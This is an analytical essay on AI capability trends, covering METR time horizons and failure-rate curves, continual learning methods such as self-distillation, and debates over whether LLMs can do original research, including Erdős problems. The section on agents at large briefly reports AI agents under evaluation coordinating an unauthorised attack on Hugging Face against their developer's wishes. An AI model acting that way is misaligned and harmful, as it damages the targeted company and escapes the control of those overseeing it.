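If a model's failure rate were constant over a task, its 80% horizon would be about 32% of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close at 25%, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally 17% to 25% as long as 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 was furthest from the constant-rate figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its first measured horizons as 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 9%. A constant failure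 rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. Opus 4.5 was worse at short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply from its success at long ones.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis that let the failure rate vary during a task. It uses a Weibull curve, which engineers also use to study how machines wear out:

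chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has not failed in the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. On this curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/k) of the 50% horizon, or about 15% when k is 0.6 and 5% when it is 0.37.

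When the reanalysis estimated k from all of Opus 4.5's results, the value was close to other models'. The model's ratio of 9% alone corresponds to a k of about 0.48, between the usual value for AI and the value for people, which would suggest that it had started to handle long tasks more as people do. The discrepancy puzzled Ord, who suspected noise.

Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to share that suspicion. They compared METR's method, which gives each model its own steepness β, with one that gives all models the same steepness. The shared steepness predicted results better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. If steepness is the same for all models, so is the ratio between the two horizons, and Opus 4.5's unusual ratio mostly reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite. Ratios below 32% across many models are better evidence against a constant failure rate than Opus 4.5's ratio of 9%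 alone.

A falling failure rate could mean that agents get better as they learn about a task, or it could come from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if the rate is constant within each one. Agents tend to fail the hard tasks early, so the runs that continue are mostly on easy ones. Ord raised this second possibility in 2025, and METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that it matters a great deal. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to the model's horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third.

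Many failures come from something in a particular task that stops the model every time, so running it again doesn't help. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks (2 in 64). In fact, they had the same result on about two-thirds. This is closer to an inability to do particular tasks than to unreliability, although later models complete many of the tasks that earlier ones couldn't.

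*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, models a task as a single contest that the agent wins or loses, rather than as a chain of steps. The task's length serves as its difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating. METR's curve has the same mathematical form. On that curve, Opus 4.5's two horizons imply that each doubling of length cuts its odds of success by about a third, so it would have a 40% chance at a task twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant failure rate. If length stands for difficulty, reducing careless errors will not be enough to extend the horizon, because the model has to become able to do harder things.

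The difference between AI and people on long tasks is the strongest hint in these data that agents still lack something. In METR's original results, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, which could point to an important inefficiency in current AI. As models have improved, their k has changed little, because the gains have come from a lower failure rate throughout the task.

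However, the human results combine people of different abilities, and the more able people account for more of the successes on long tasks. This would produce the same shape even if nobody ever corrected a mistake. The human curve also isn't better at every task length, because if two workers have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower k does better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

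The choice of curve matters most for work that has to be right nearly every time. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while the Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 implies about 15 seconds. Ord estimates that METR's curve gives a 99% horizon some 20 times longer than the Weibull one, and we can't tell from the data which of those two is right. METR says that measuring the 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones. So we can't infer much from the headline figures about when a firm could let an agent run its payroll unsupervised.

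*AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* describes a related weakness. When agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly, newer models were much more accurate than older ones but not much more consistent. Whether an attempt would succeed had become somewhat more predictable, but the steps an agent took and the cost of each attempt varied almost as much as before.

### Agents at large and at work

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating coordinated an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one of several agent-driven hacking incidents that year, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes. The attack is more dramatic evidence of agency than any benchmark result, and makes it hard to argue that systems built on LLMs can't pursue a goal persistently or work together.

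The attack is weaker evidence that agents can do a job, because an intrusion can succeed even if most attempts fail, while an employee who ruins most of her projects loses her job. The agents were also pursuing something their developer did not want. An agent can be persistent and still lack the judgement to know which goals are worth pursuing, or when to stop and ask.

Agents look much less capable in data on ordinary work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues from figures released by OpenAI and Google that agents manage far shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend suggests. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam blames the benchmarks' bias toward tasks that a program can mark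 right or wrong. An earlier test, reported in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, supports his argument. In early 2026, the best model solved about 8% of a set of real engineering problems, each of which had delayed an OpenAI project by more than a day. Models have improved since.

METR's findings explain part of the difference. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for "messiness", based on features such as limited resources and changing surroundings, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. METR also reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Both findings suggest that the horizon for real work is shorter than the headline figure. But agents improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on clean ones, so messiness doesn't obviously explain why OpenAI's figure grew slowly.

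Familiarity with the code may explain more of the gap between agents' horizons on the benchmark and at work. When METR had people fix problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' performance fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's. METR's horizons also use the times of people new to the code, while a company would usually judge a task by how long its own staff take. Dividing the 16 hours measured for Mythos by 5 to 18 gives between 53 minutes and about 3 hours of an experienced employee's time. METR based the ratio on a small set of problems, so the conversion is rough, but it shows that the same agent can have a long horizon on the benchmark and a short one at work.

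A fixed conversion can't explain slower growth, though. OpenAI's staff may assign harder tasks as agents improve, which would hold down the measured horizon even as the agents became more useful. Or companies may be training their models on tasks like METR's, so that progress on those tasks overstates progress on other tasks. Four months of figures from one company are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right. Naam is also comparing these figures with extrapolations, because METR's original chart ends with Mythos.

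If familiarity accounts for much of the gap, longer horizons on self-contained tasks will not be enough to close it. The contractors in METR's test were skilled programmers who could presumably have become as fast as the maintainers after a few months of working on the software. But an agent whose weights stay fixed carries little from one task to the next beyond any notes its scaffolding keeps.

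## Learning on the job

An LLM that closes a firm's accounts every month for a year is no better at it in December than in January, unless someone has improved its instructions or it has kept useful notes. A human bookkeeper would have learned by then which suppliers invoice twice and which managers lose receipts. Many researchers regard LLMs' lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, as a serious obstacle to AGI. Others expect longer inputs and better notes to make up for it.

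### Why the weights stay fixed

Companies update their models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new abruptly destroys what it learned before. Researchers first observed this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, it is just as inevitable in modern LLMs.

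A network with two weights is enough to show how training on a new fact can erase an old one. Suppose the network multiplies two inputs by its weights, a and b, and adds the results. It first learns that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2, with a = 1 and b = 1. A developer then trains it only on a second fact, that (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is zero, b doesn't affect the error, so training changes only a, which rises to 3. The network now gives 4 for (1, 1). It could have fit both facts with a = 3 and b = −1, but training on the second fact alone didn't change b.

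Developers can prevent this by mixing old examples with the new ones, but an LLM would need to train again on a great deal of old material at every update, which is slow and expensive. People forget too, but gradually. Transformer attributes this partly to the hippocampus, which stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes more slowly.

Companies would have reasons to keep the weights fixed even if forgetting were solved. If a model learned from every conversation, users could deliberately teach it racism. Separate weights for each customer would also be expensive, because a chip works efficiently only when many conversations use the same weights. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 conversations at once to make full use of the hardware.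 Running private weights for one person might take over 100 times as much compute for the same work.

### What each method keeps

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes LLMs as having two superhuman memories, one in the weights and one in the input, with no way to move information between them. Developers can work around this in several ways.

| Method | Location of the lesson | What survives the session | Main weakness |
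|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | The current input | Nothing | Limited space |
| Written notes | Files or summaries that the model rereads | Whatever the model wrote down | Some skills are hard to put into words |
| Retrieval | A database that the model searches | Exact records | The model has to know what to look for |
| Weight updates | The model itself | Skills and facts, with no need to reread them | Possible damage to older knowledge |

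Suppose an AI bookkeeper discovers in March that a supplier has sent the same invoice twice. With in-context learning alone, it would watch for duplicates only until the session ended. If it saved a note to check that supplier's invoices, the note would still help in April. Retrieval would let it find the March invoices, but only if it searched for them. A good weight update might make it more likely to notice duplicates from any supplier, including new ones.

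Companies can already make small weight updates cheaply. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), they freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights that takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way. LoRA works well for modest adjustments, but Transformer reports that it can't handle larger changes in skill.

### Patel's argument

In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel rated LLMs five out of ten at tidying transcripts and choosing clips, tasks that should suit a language model. His complaint was that they did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and adjusting, but all he could do for a model was rewrite its prompt.

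He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes about what went wrong. No student would play well on the first attempt, however good the notes were. LLMs did learn his preferences during a session, and they began to suggest good paragraphs after he had rewritten a few. But they lost what they had learned when the session ended, and summaries kept only part of it. Anthropic's coding agent would undo an improvement he had worked hard to make with it, because the summary left out the reason for it.

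Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 one could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Continual learning therefore accounts for much of the delay in his forecast.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the difference between LLMs and people is one of degree. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. LLMs are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but they were improving at both. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would fix Patel's podcasting problems, and that software engineering agents were failing for other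 reasons well before on-the-job learning could matter. In METR's transcripts of failed attempts, agents repeated commands and quit early, which supports his last point, at least for models up to 2024.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the forecast *AI 2027*, agreed with much of the essay but gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He expected automated programmers to speed up AI research so much that an advance that seemed due in 2032 would come within months of their arrival. If he is right, the lack of continual learning delays AGI only if AI needs that ability to do the research that would develop it.

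### Verifiable and grindable work

Patel developed the argument in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast. AI companies were betting that reinforcement learning on millions of automatically checked tasks would produce a general problem-solver. Patel asked why, if they were right, AI had improved so much more slowly at using computers than at coding. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop, so a shortage of checkable tasks can't explain the gap.

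He answered that a task also has to be "grindable", meaning developers can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. For a coding task, they can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program with a missing feature, but they can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

Grindability matters so much because models learn little from each attempt. If a model succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries, running 1,000 attempts in parallel gives it a 63% chance of at least one success to learn from, perhaps in an afternoon. A business takes years to succeed or fail, and nobody can restart it 1,000 times to find out which decision mattered. Patel makes the same point about court cases and elections.

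He also gave other reasons, including that models see far less computer-use data in pre-training and that video quickly fills up their input. He expected the problem with computer use itself to fade once models could build accurate copies of common applications to practise on. Researchers already use such copies, including a simulated Gmail in which a program checks whether the agent has created and applied the right label. Slow progress on computer use is weak evidence that LLMs need a new learning method, since better simulators may be enough. His argument is stronger for jobs that nobody can simulate accurately.

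### Six months of work in one input

Patel also gave an argument against his own position. Models may need a million times as much data as people, but a company pays for training once and uses the result in billions of sessions. A $1 billion training run spread over 10 billion sessions would add 10 cents to the cost of each. On this view, models only have to learn quickly within a session, and reinforcement learning has been making them better at that.

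Managers often say that a new employee isn't productive for six months. If a model could hold six months of experience in its input, it might not need to update its weights. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens per minute of thought, a worker's thoughts over six months of 40-hour weeks come to about 6.2 million tokens. Several companies offered inputs of 1 to 2 million tokens around the start of 2026. Inputs would have to grow three- to sixfold to hold those thoughts, which doesn't sound like a fundamental barrier, but everything the worker saw and heard would take far more space.

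Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further and argues that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free", as quoted in Transformer. The best evidence for his side is that GPT-6 Astra, with the Provider Adapter, learned nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games without any change to its weights.

But those games are short compared with a job. Patel doubts that training on short tasks will prepare models for six months of experience. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained on short inputs may do worse when given long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it. The remark could equally mean that companies need to train on longer inputs, which would be expensive but require no new idea.

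His other objections would hold even if models handled long inputs well. A model must store intermediate results for every token it reads, so its memory use grows with experience. People compress what they learn, which he thinks helps them apply it to new cases. He also estimates that AI companies use 30% to 50% of their compute to serve users, which reveals the mistakes a model makes in practice but does little to improve the model. Longer inputs would help one copy of a model do its job, but would not by themselves pass what it learned to the next copy.

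### A model that teaches itself

A method from early 2026 provides one of the missing ways for a model to store what it learns from its input in its weights. To teach a model from an expert's examples, developers normally use supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce the expert's answers. This pushes the model towards text it would not have written, and the model tends to forget other things. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because the model learns from its own attempts, but it needs a reward, which many jobs don't provide.

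Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, combined the two approaches by using one model as both teacher and student:

1. They give the teacher a task and an expert's answer to it. The student gets only the task.
2. The student writes its own answer.
3. At each token of that answer, they compare the probabilities that student and teacher assign to the possible next tokens.
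4. They adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, then repeat with more tasks.

Suppose the student has begun a reply and gives the right software tool a 20% chance of coming next. The teacher has seen the expert's answer and gives it 90%. Training moves the student's 20% upwards, so the student later tends to choose that tool without having seen an example. For a task x and an expert's answer c, the training aims to minimise

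average of log [p(y | x) ÷ p(y | x, c)]

over the answers y that the student writes. This average is zero when the student, without the example, behaves exactly as the teacher does with it. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results from a version with the roles of student and teacher swapped.

The method works only if the example makes the teacher better without changing how it writes very much. The researchers checked both conditions with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on requests that required choosing the right software tool. The model solved 42% of them on its own and 100% when shown an expert's answer to each request. A perfect score is unsurprising when the model can see an answer, but its reasoning was also valid in all 50 cases the researchers read.

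They also measured how far each approach moved the model from its original behaviour. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning. This means the teacher's outputs were on average about twice as probable under the teacher as under the original model (e^0.68), while the ratio for the fine-tuned model was about 3.5. When they taught one model three skills in sequence, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, whereas with supervised fine-tuning, performance on each skill fell once training on the next began.

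An independent comparison was less encouraging. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), from researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, another small model. The model learned tool use, then financial questions, then biology, from 500 examples each. Only self-distillation left all three scores at or above their starting points. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, raised the financial score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain while the model learned biology.

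The same researchers then trained the model on facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. They also tested it on facts that had stayed the same, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer matches the correct one. With self-distillation, F1 fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 over three rounds, so learning the changes had made the model worse at recalling facts that were still true. But the researchers had altered the method by using the previous version of the model as the teacher, so the poor result may not apply to the original design.

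No method did well on every task. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, was the best of the weight-updating methods on changed facts but did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the reward was mostly noise. Written notes raised a larger model's success rate on sequences of three actions in the simulated Gmail from 32.4% to 46.5%. The researchers concluded that different kinds of change need different kinds of update. They tested Qwen3-8B, which is far weaker than the leading models, without its reasoning mode, so the ranking could easily change at larger scale.

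Other researchers are already revising self-distillation. *iSDFT* (2026) observes that the technique treats the teacher's prediction as the complete solution, which favours learning new things over preserving old ones. It proposes a target that can stop partway towards that prediction.

### Two predictions from Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was not as difficult as it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reports that this led some people to wonder whether Anthropic knew something others didn't.

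If it did, the result was not public by December 2026. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's memory in June with a system called Dreaming, which works in the background to combine what it has recorded about a user, but Turing Post notes that this memory is stored outside the model's weights. In August, Patel was still writing about continual learning as something to come. In September, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra answered that continual learning might remain unsolved and models might fail to generalise beyond their training tasks, though he thought this outcome unlikely.

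The research published in November is also some way from a solution. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly, without training. Its best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, in eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The point of continual learning is to accumulate gains, but these gains did not accumulate because every session began with the original weights. The Rio Times found no independent replication.

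Another project, Synapse from Georgia Tech, has an LLM write practice articles and questions about new events and then trains a model on them. Inc. Russia reports a test on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, which no model could have read about. After this training, Meta's Llama 3.1 answered 73.67% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternatives. But the updated models sometimes did worse than a database search on exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed.

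Amodei's claim was too vague to be wrong, and the steady arrival of partial methods fits it reasonably well. Douglas's prediction seems to have failed if he meant products that learn lasting skills through their weights, but he could argue that notes and long inputs had become satisfying enough. Patel gave an anecdote that supports this argument in an advertisement with his September interview. He said his team used an agent, Grok Bot, which consulted a file of his preferences to suggest edits and pick clips, one of the jobs he had found LLMs mediocre at in 2025. The anecdote is poor evidence because it's a paid endorsement, but it describes an agent using written notes to do work that he had thought would need something better.

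### Sutton and Javed

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Rich Sutton says that all learning is continual, and that people need the phrase "continual learning" only because they have become used to systems that stop learning. He and Javed, his former student, founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience instead of from human data.

Sutton and Javed base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and it has to keep revising its approximation as its circumstances change. For the same reason, they consider synthetic training data a big mistake. They think every simulator leaves out too much, which goes further than Patel's worry that some jobs are too hard to simulate.

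Sutton has experimental support for part of this. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024), a *Nature* paper he co-wrote, showed that networks which keep training on new tasks gradually lose the ability to learn, until they do no better than a shallow network. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, since a network could remember everything and still be unable to learn more. The paper's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units so that some are always free to learn.

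Sutton now calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind that algorithm. The paper doesn't establish this, because its experiments used image recognition and reinforcement-learning problems and mainly tested the ability to learn new things. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, but a new company's goal, stated in a promotional interview, is weak evidence of when anyone will achieve it.

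### If the copies pool what they learn

An employee can pass on what she knows only by explaining or demonstrating it. Copies of an LLM start with the same weights, so a company might be able to merge what each copy learns into the model they all share. If 10,000 copies worked for a week, the merged model could learn from up to 192 years of experience. Patel argued in 2025 that such a system might in effect become a superintelligence quite rapidly, even without further algorithmic progress.

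METR's maintainers worked 5 to 18 times as fast on their own software as skilled outsiders did, which gives a rough idea of how much familiarity alone could add. If agents gained as much from learning a firm's software, they could handle tasks 5 to 18 times as long as before, measured by the time experienced employees need. That is 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or about 10 to 18 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time METR measured from 2023. The change might barely show up on METR's benchmark, because its tasks are new to the agent.

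Pooling what the copies learn would probably help less than their number suggests. In December 2025, Patel wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, perhaps following a power law. If useful learning grew with the square root of the number of copies, a million copies would learn about 32 times as much as a thousand. Patel also expects merging separately updated weights to be harder than updating one customer's copy. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, a June 2026 paper mentioned by Turing Post, found that repeated rounds of learning can make a model collapse instead of improving it. Greenblatt pointed out that progress would be slower if learning efficiently from each experience took a lot of compute.

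The change could also come in stages. *AI 2027* imagined companies fine-tuning their models on new data, including experience from real jobs, every week and later every day, before better methods replaced this clumsy one. Patel likewise expects a broken early version before one that learns as people do, because companies have reason to release any advance quickly. Once a version worked, though, the company with the most users would collect the most experience, which would improve its model and attract more users. Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months before releasing it publicly in June 2026. If models learned mainly from deployment, a company that waited that long would miss four months of learning, so Patel expects companies to release their best models sooner.

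## Original research

An AI that could do original research might develop continual learning and anything else LLMs turn out to lack. Kokotajlo relied on this possibility in his reply to Patel. A weakness in research is therefore a more serious problem for short timelines than a weakness in agency or memory, because people, rather than AI, would have to fix it.

Research includes choosing problems, forming the concepts needed to think about them, and solving them. These steps can happen decades apart. In 1948 Claude Shannon defined the capacity of a noisy communication channel, and engineers then spent decades designing codes that approached that limit. Their work was hard, but they knew what they were looking for and could measure how close they were. LLMs became very good in 2026 at solving problems that people had posed. There is much less evidence that they can choose good problems or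 form useful concepts.

### Ruthenis's predictions

In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), LessWrong writer Thane Ruthenis argued that LLMs can solve the problems whose solutions are in their training data, plus close variations on them. He said people overestimate how far LLMs generalise because nobody knows what the data contains. A person who can do one task can usually do a very similar one, but an LLM may fail at it. Research requires many steps away from anything memorised, and Ruthenis expected LLMs to go wrong over that many steps.

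Ruthenis also explained why LLMs can seem more inventive than they are. Suppose a chemist asks an LLM for 20 hypotheses and pursues the one that looks right to her. Choosing one of 20 takes only about 4.3 bits of information, so the model seems to have contributed nearly everything. But if the model would have chosen no better than chance, the discovery depended on her choice. Ruthenis wrote that people had expected this weakness in choosing to be easy to fix since GPT-3.5, but it had not been.

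Several of Ruthenis's predictions can now be checked. He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and the pattern to continue through GPT-6. By these names he meant models trained with 100 to 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, and he doubted that OpenAI would call such a model GPT-5, so comparing models by name is a weak test of his prediction. The growth in time horizons and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that he was too pessimistic about abilities. However, he had said in advance that benchmark jumps would be meaningless, which protects his prediction from this evidence but also makes it hard to test.

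Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2025, though he said it might take years. Epoch AI added a harder fourth tier after he wrote. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, and Epoch declared it saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Ruthenis didn't expect this kind of progress to lead to mathematics being "solved". If it did, he wrote, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might be wrong.

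His two predictions about research were that reinforcement learning would not generalise far beyond work that is easy to check, and that reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. A comment on *A Bear Case*, apparently his, gives the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right.

### The insight objection

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a July 2025 written debate with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen emphasized insight. He distinguished copying an idea from arriving at it oneself, even if someone else had it first. On his view, a small child works out what a chair is largely alone and then attaches the word to it, while LLMs mostly learn the concept from people who already have it.

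Tsvi thought general intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search, and researchers have no strong evidence that they have found most of them. A pile of steel doesn't become a bridge by chance, so we shouldn't assume that a big enough network contains these ideas. If nobody knows how many are missing, the date of AGI is very uncertain, and there's a substantial chance that it is decades away.

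He gave less than a 4% chance that the kind of work AI companies were doing would lead to AGI by 2030. His definition of AGI in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* is unusually strict: AI that has very large effects on the world in the same way humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out. Abram preferred to talk about AI that does almost everything better than people, and began the debate by giving it a 50% to 60% chance of arriving by about 2030.

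Their disagreement was partly about what LLMs' progress shows. Tsvi compared extending the trend to seeing the number of horses pulling a carriage double repeatedly, from one to eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles became far more powerful only after people invented something other than horses to pull them. He attributed LLMs' rapid rise to absorbing what people had written, which can happen only once. Text also omits most of the thinking behind discoveries. For example, mathematicians publish finished proofs but not the failed attempts.

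Abram replied that reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks had changed this, so the limit is now what developers can test rather than what people have written down. He also pointed out that AI companies had changed their methods when the old ones stopped being enough, adding chat training in 2022 and reasoning training in 2024. If they hit an obstacle, they can try one fix after another, because a failed attempt at making AI more capable usually wastes only time and money.

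His most important argument was that AI might speed up research a great deal without having insights. He thought the work of trying ideas had held back AI research more than a shortage of them. A professor's idea might take several generations of graduate students 30 years to implement. If AI could write the software in weeks, researchers could test old ideas in combination and learn much sooner which ones were wrong.

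Tsvi accepted that AI would speed up some research, but he doubted it would more than double the speed of the research that leads to AGI. He thought that most researchers never have the kind of idea that is missing, and that a few have one once, after a long struggle. Giving a researcher ten times as much free time would therefore not produce ten times as many such ideas. He also argued that working three times as fast doesn't help a company much if it is working on the wrong thing.

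By the end, Abram had lowered his estimate to about 30%. Companies had made a major change of method only about once every two years, so he expected people to manage one or two more before AI made research much faster. Either those would have to be enough, or scaling alone would have to work before the money ran out around 2028. He and Tsvi still disagreed widely, since the odds at 30% are about ten times the odds at 4%.

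Tsvi named three things that LLMs probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

- come up on their own with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those people come up with;
- do insightful science on their own;
- match the LLMs of 2025 with 300 times less training data.

He later thought 300 was too low. He meant that a model could not match them after reading only ten times as much as a well-read person has by age 40. Someone who reads a book a week from age 10 to 40 reads about 1,560 books, or 200 million tokens at 130,000 tokens a book. Ten times that is 2 billion tokens, about 1/7,500 of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Abram noted that small models had already reached GPT-2's level on roughly as much language as a person learns from, and thought a bigger effort might reach GPT-4's level on the same amount. Tsvi answered that GPT-2's level was much worse.

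Abram imagined that by mid-2027, experienced programmers and mathematicians would be able to hand much of their work to AI and find that this mostly worked. He did not assume the AI would be very creative, but he thought it would give people about a 30% chance of building strongly superhuman AI within a few more years.

### Numberwang

Both sides of this debate relied heavily on impressions from conversations with LLMs. In January 2025 eggsyntax and ncase had published a small experiment, *Numberwang*, that tested whether LLMs could carry out a simple version of the scientific process. Each model saw three lists of whole numbers that followed a hidden rule. It proposed hypotheses and five new lists to test them, then learned which of them followed the rule. It could repeat this for up to 19 rounds before giving a final answer.

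One set of examples was [3, 3, 6, 9, 9, 18], [7, 7, 14, 21] and [4, 4, 8]. The rule is that each number after the first either repeats the previous one or is the sum of the previous two, but a model might guess that every number has to be a multiple of the first. Testing [5, 5, 10] wouldn't reveal the mistake, because that list fits both rules, but testing [4, 4, 12] would, because it fits only the guess.

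Eleven models each attempted ten rules and found 11% on average. Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four, o1-preview found three, five others found one each, and four found none. In about a quarter of cases, the model failed because it couldn't produce answers in the required format. Apart from these formatting errors, the most common failure was confirmation bias. The models often didn't try to disprove their hypotheses, although the prompt instructed them to. When a result contradicted a hypothesis, some added exceptions to it instead of dropping it.

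People make the same mistake. The game comes from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Only about 20% of people found the rule, although Wason used just one rule and deliberately chose a misleading example. When eggsyntax and ncase played four informal rounds against each other, they found every rule within 11 turns. That suggests the best models were worse than two motivated people who knew about this mistake, but the rules were different and the sample is tiny.

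A more serious flaw in the pilot was that some of the rules were probably in the models' training data. The models did surprisingly well, for instance, on a rule resembling the hailstone sequence, a well-known mathematical puzzle. For a larger study, eggsyntax and ncase planned to randomly generate small artificial worlds with invented names for everything. A world might contain eight "zorples", each with some amount of "zibblosity", which doubles when someone "splorficates" the zorple. The model would choose experiments, an automated assistant would report the results, and a final test would show whether the model had worked out the world's laws.

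In early 2026 eggsyntax still listed that study as forthcoming, but reported in *General Reasoning in LLMs* that LLMs could do scientific research in these unfamiliar toy worlds, though unreliably. This is encouraging for those who expect LLMs to become researchers, because the models couldn't have memorised the laws of a world that someone had just made up. It is hard to tell how encouraging without knowing the success rates or how complex the worlds were. The design also gives the model a list of the properties and operations that matter, so it tests whether a model can find relationships between existing concepts, not whether it can invent a new one, as Shannon had to.

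Others have built similar tests. Hugging Face's *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* uses Eleusis, a 1950s card game with a hidden rule, partly to test whether a model commits to a theory once it has enough evidence and not before. This matters because a brilliant but overconfident researcher can waste years on a dead end.

### Mathematics in 2026

Real mathematics has since provided much better evidence than toy worlds. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems when he died in 1996. A website lists 1,179 of his conjectures, ranging from minor curiosities to central questions, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. In February 2026 the magazine reported that LLMs had recently helped to solve some long-standing problems, but it described those problems as minor.

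That description was out of date by the end of May. Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem about a generalisation of prime numbers, and it found a solution. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) counts this as one of two significant solutions from LLMs in a single month.

The other concerned the unit distance problem from 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points give four such pairs when arranged as a unit square, and five when arranged as two unit equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine's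 *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

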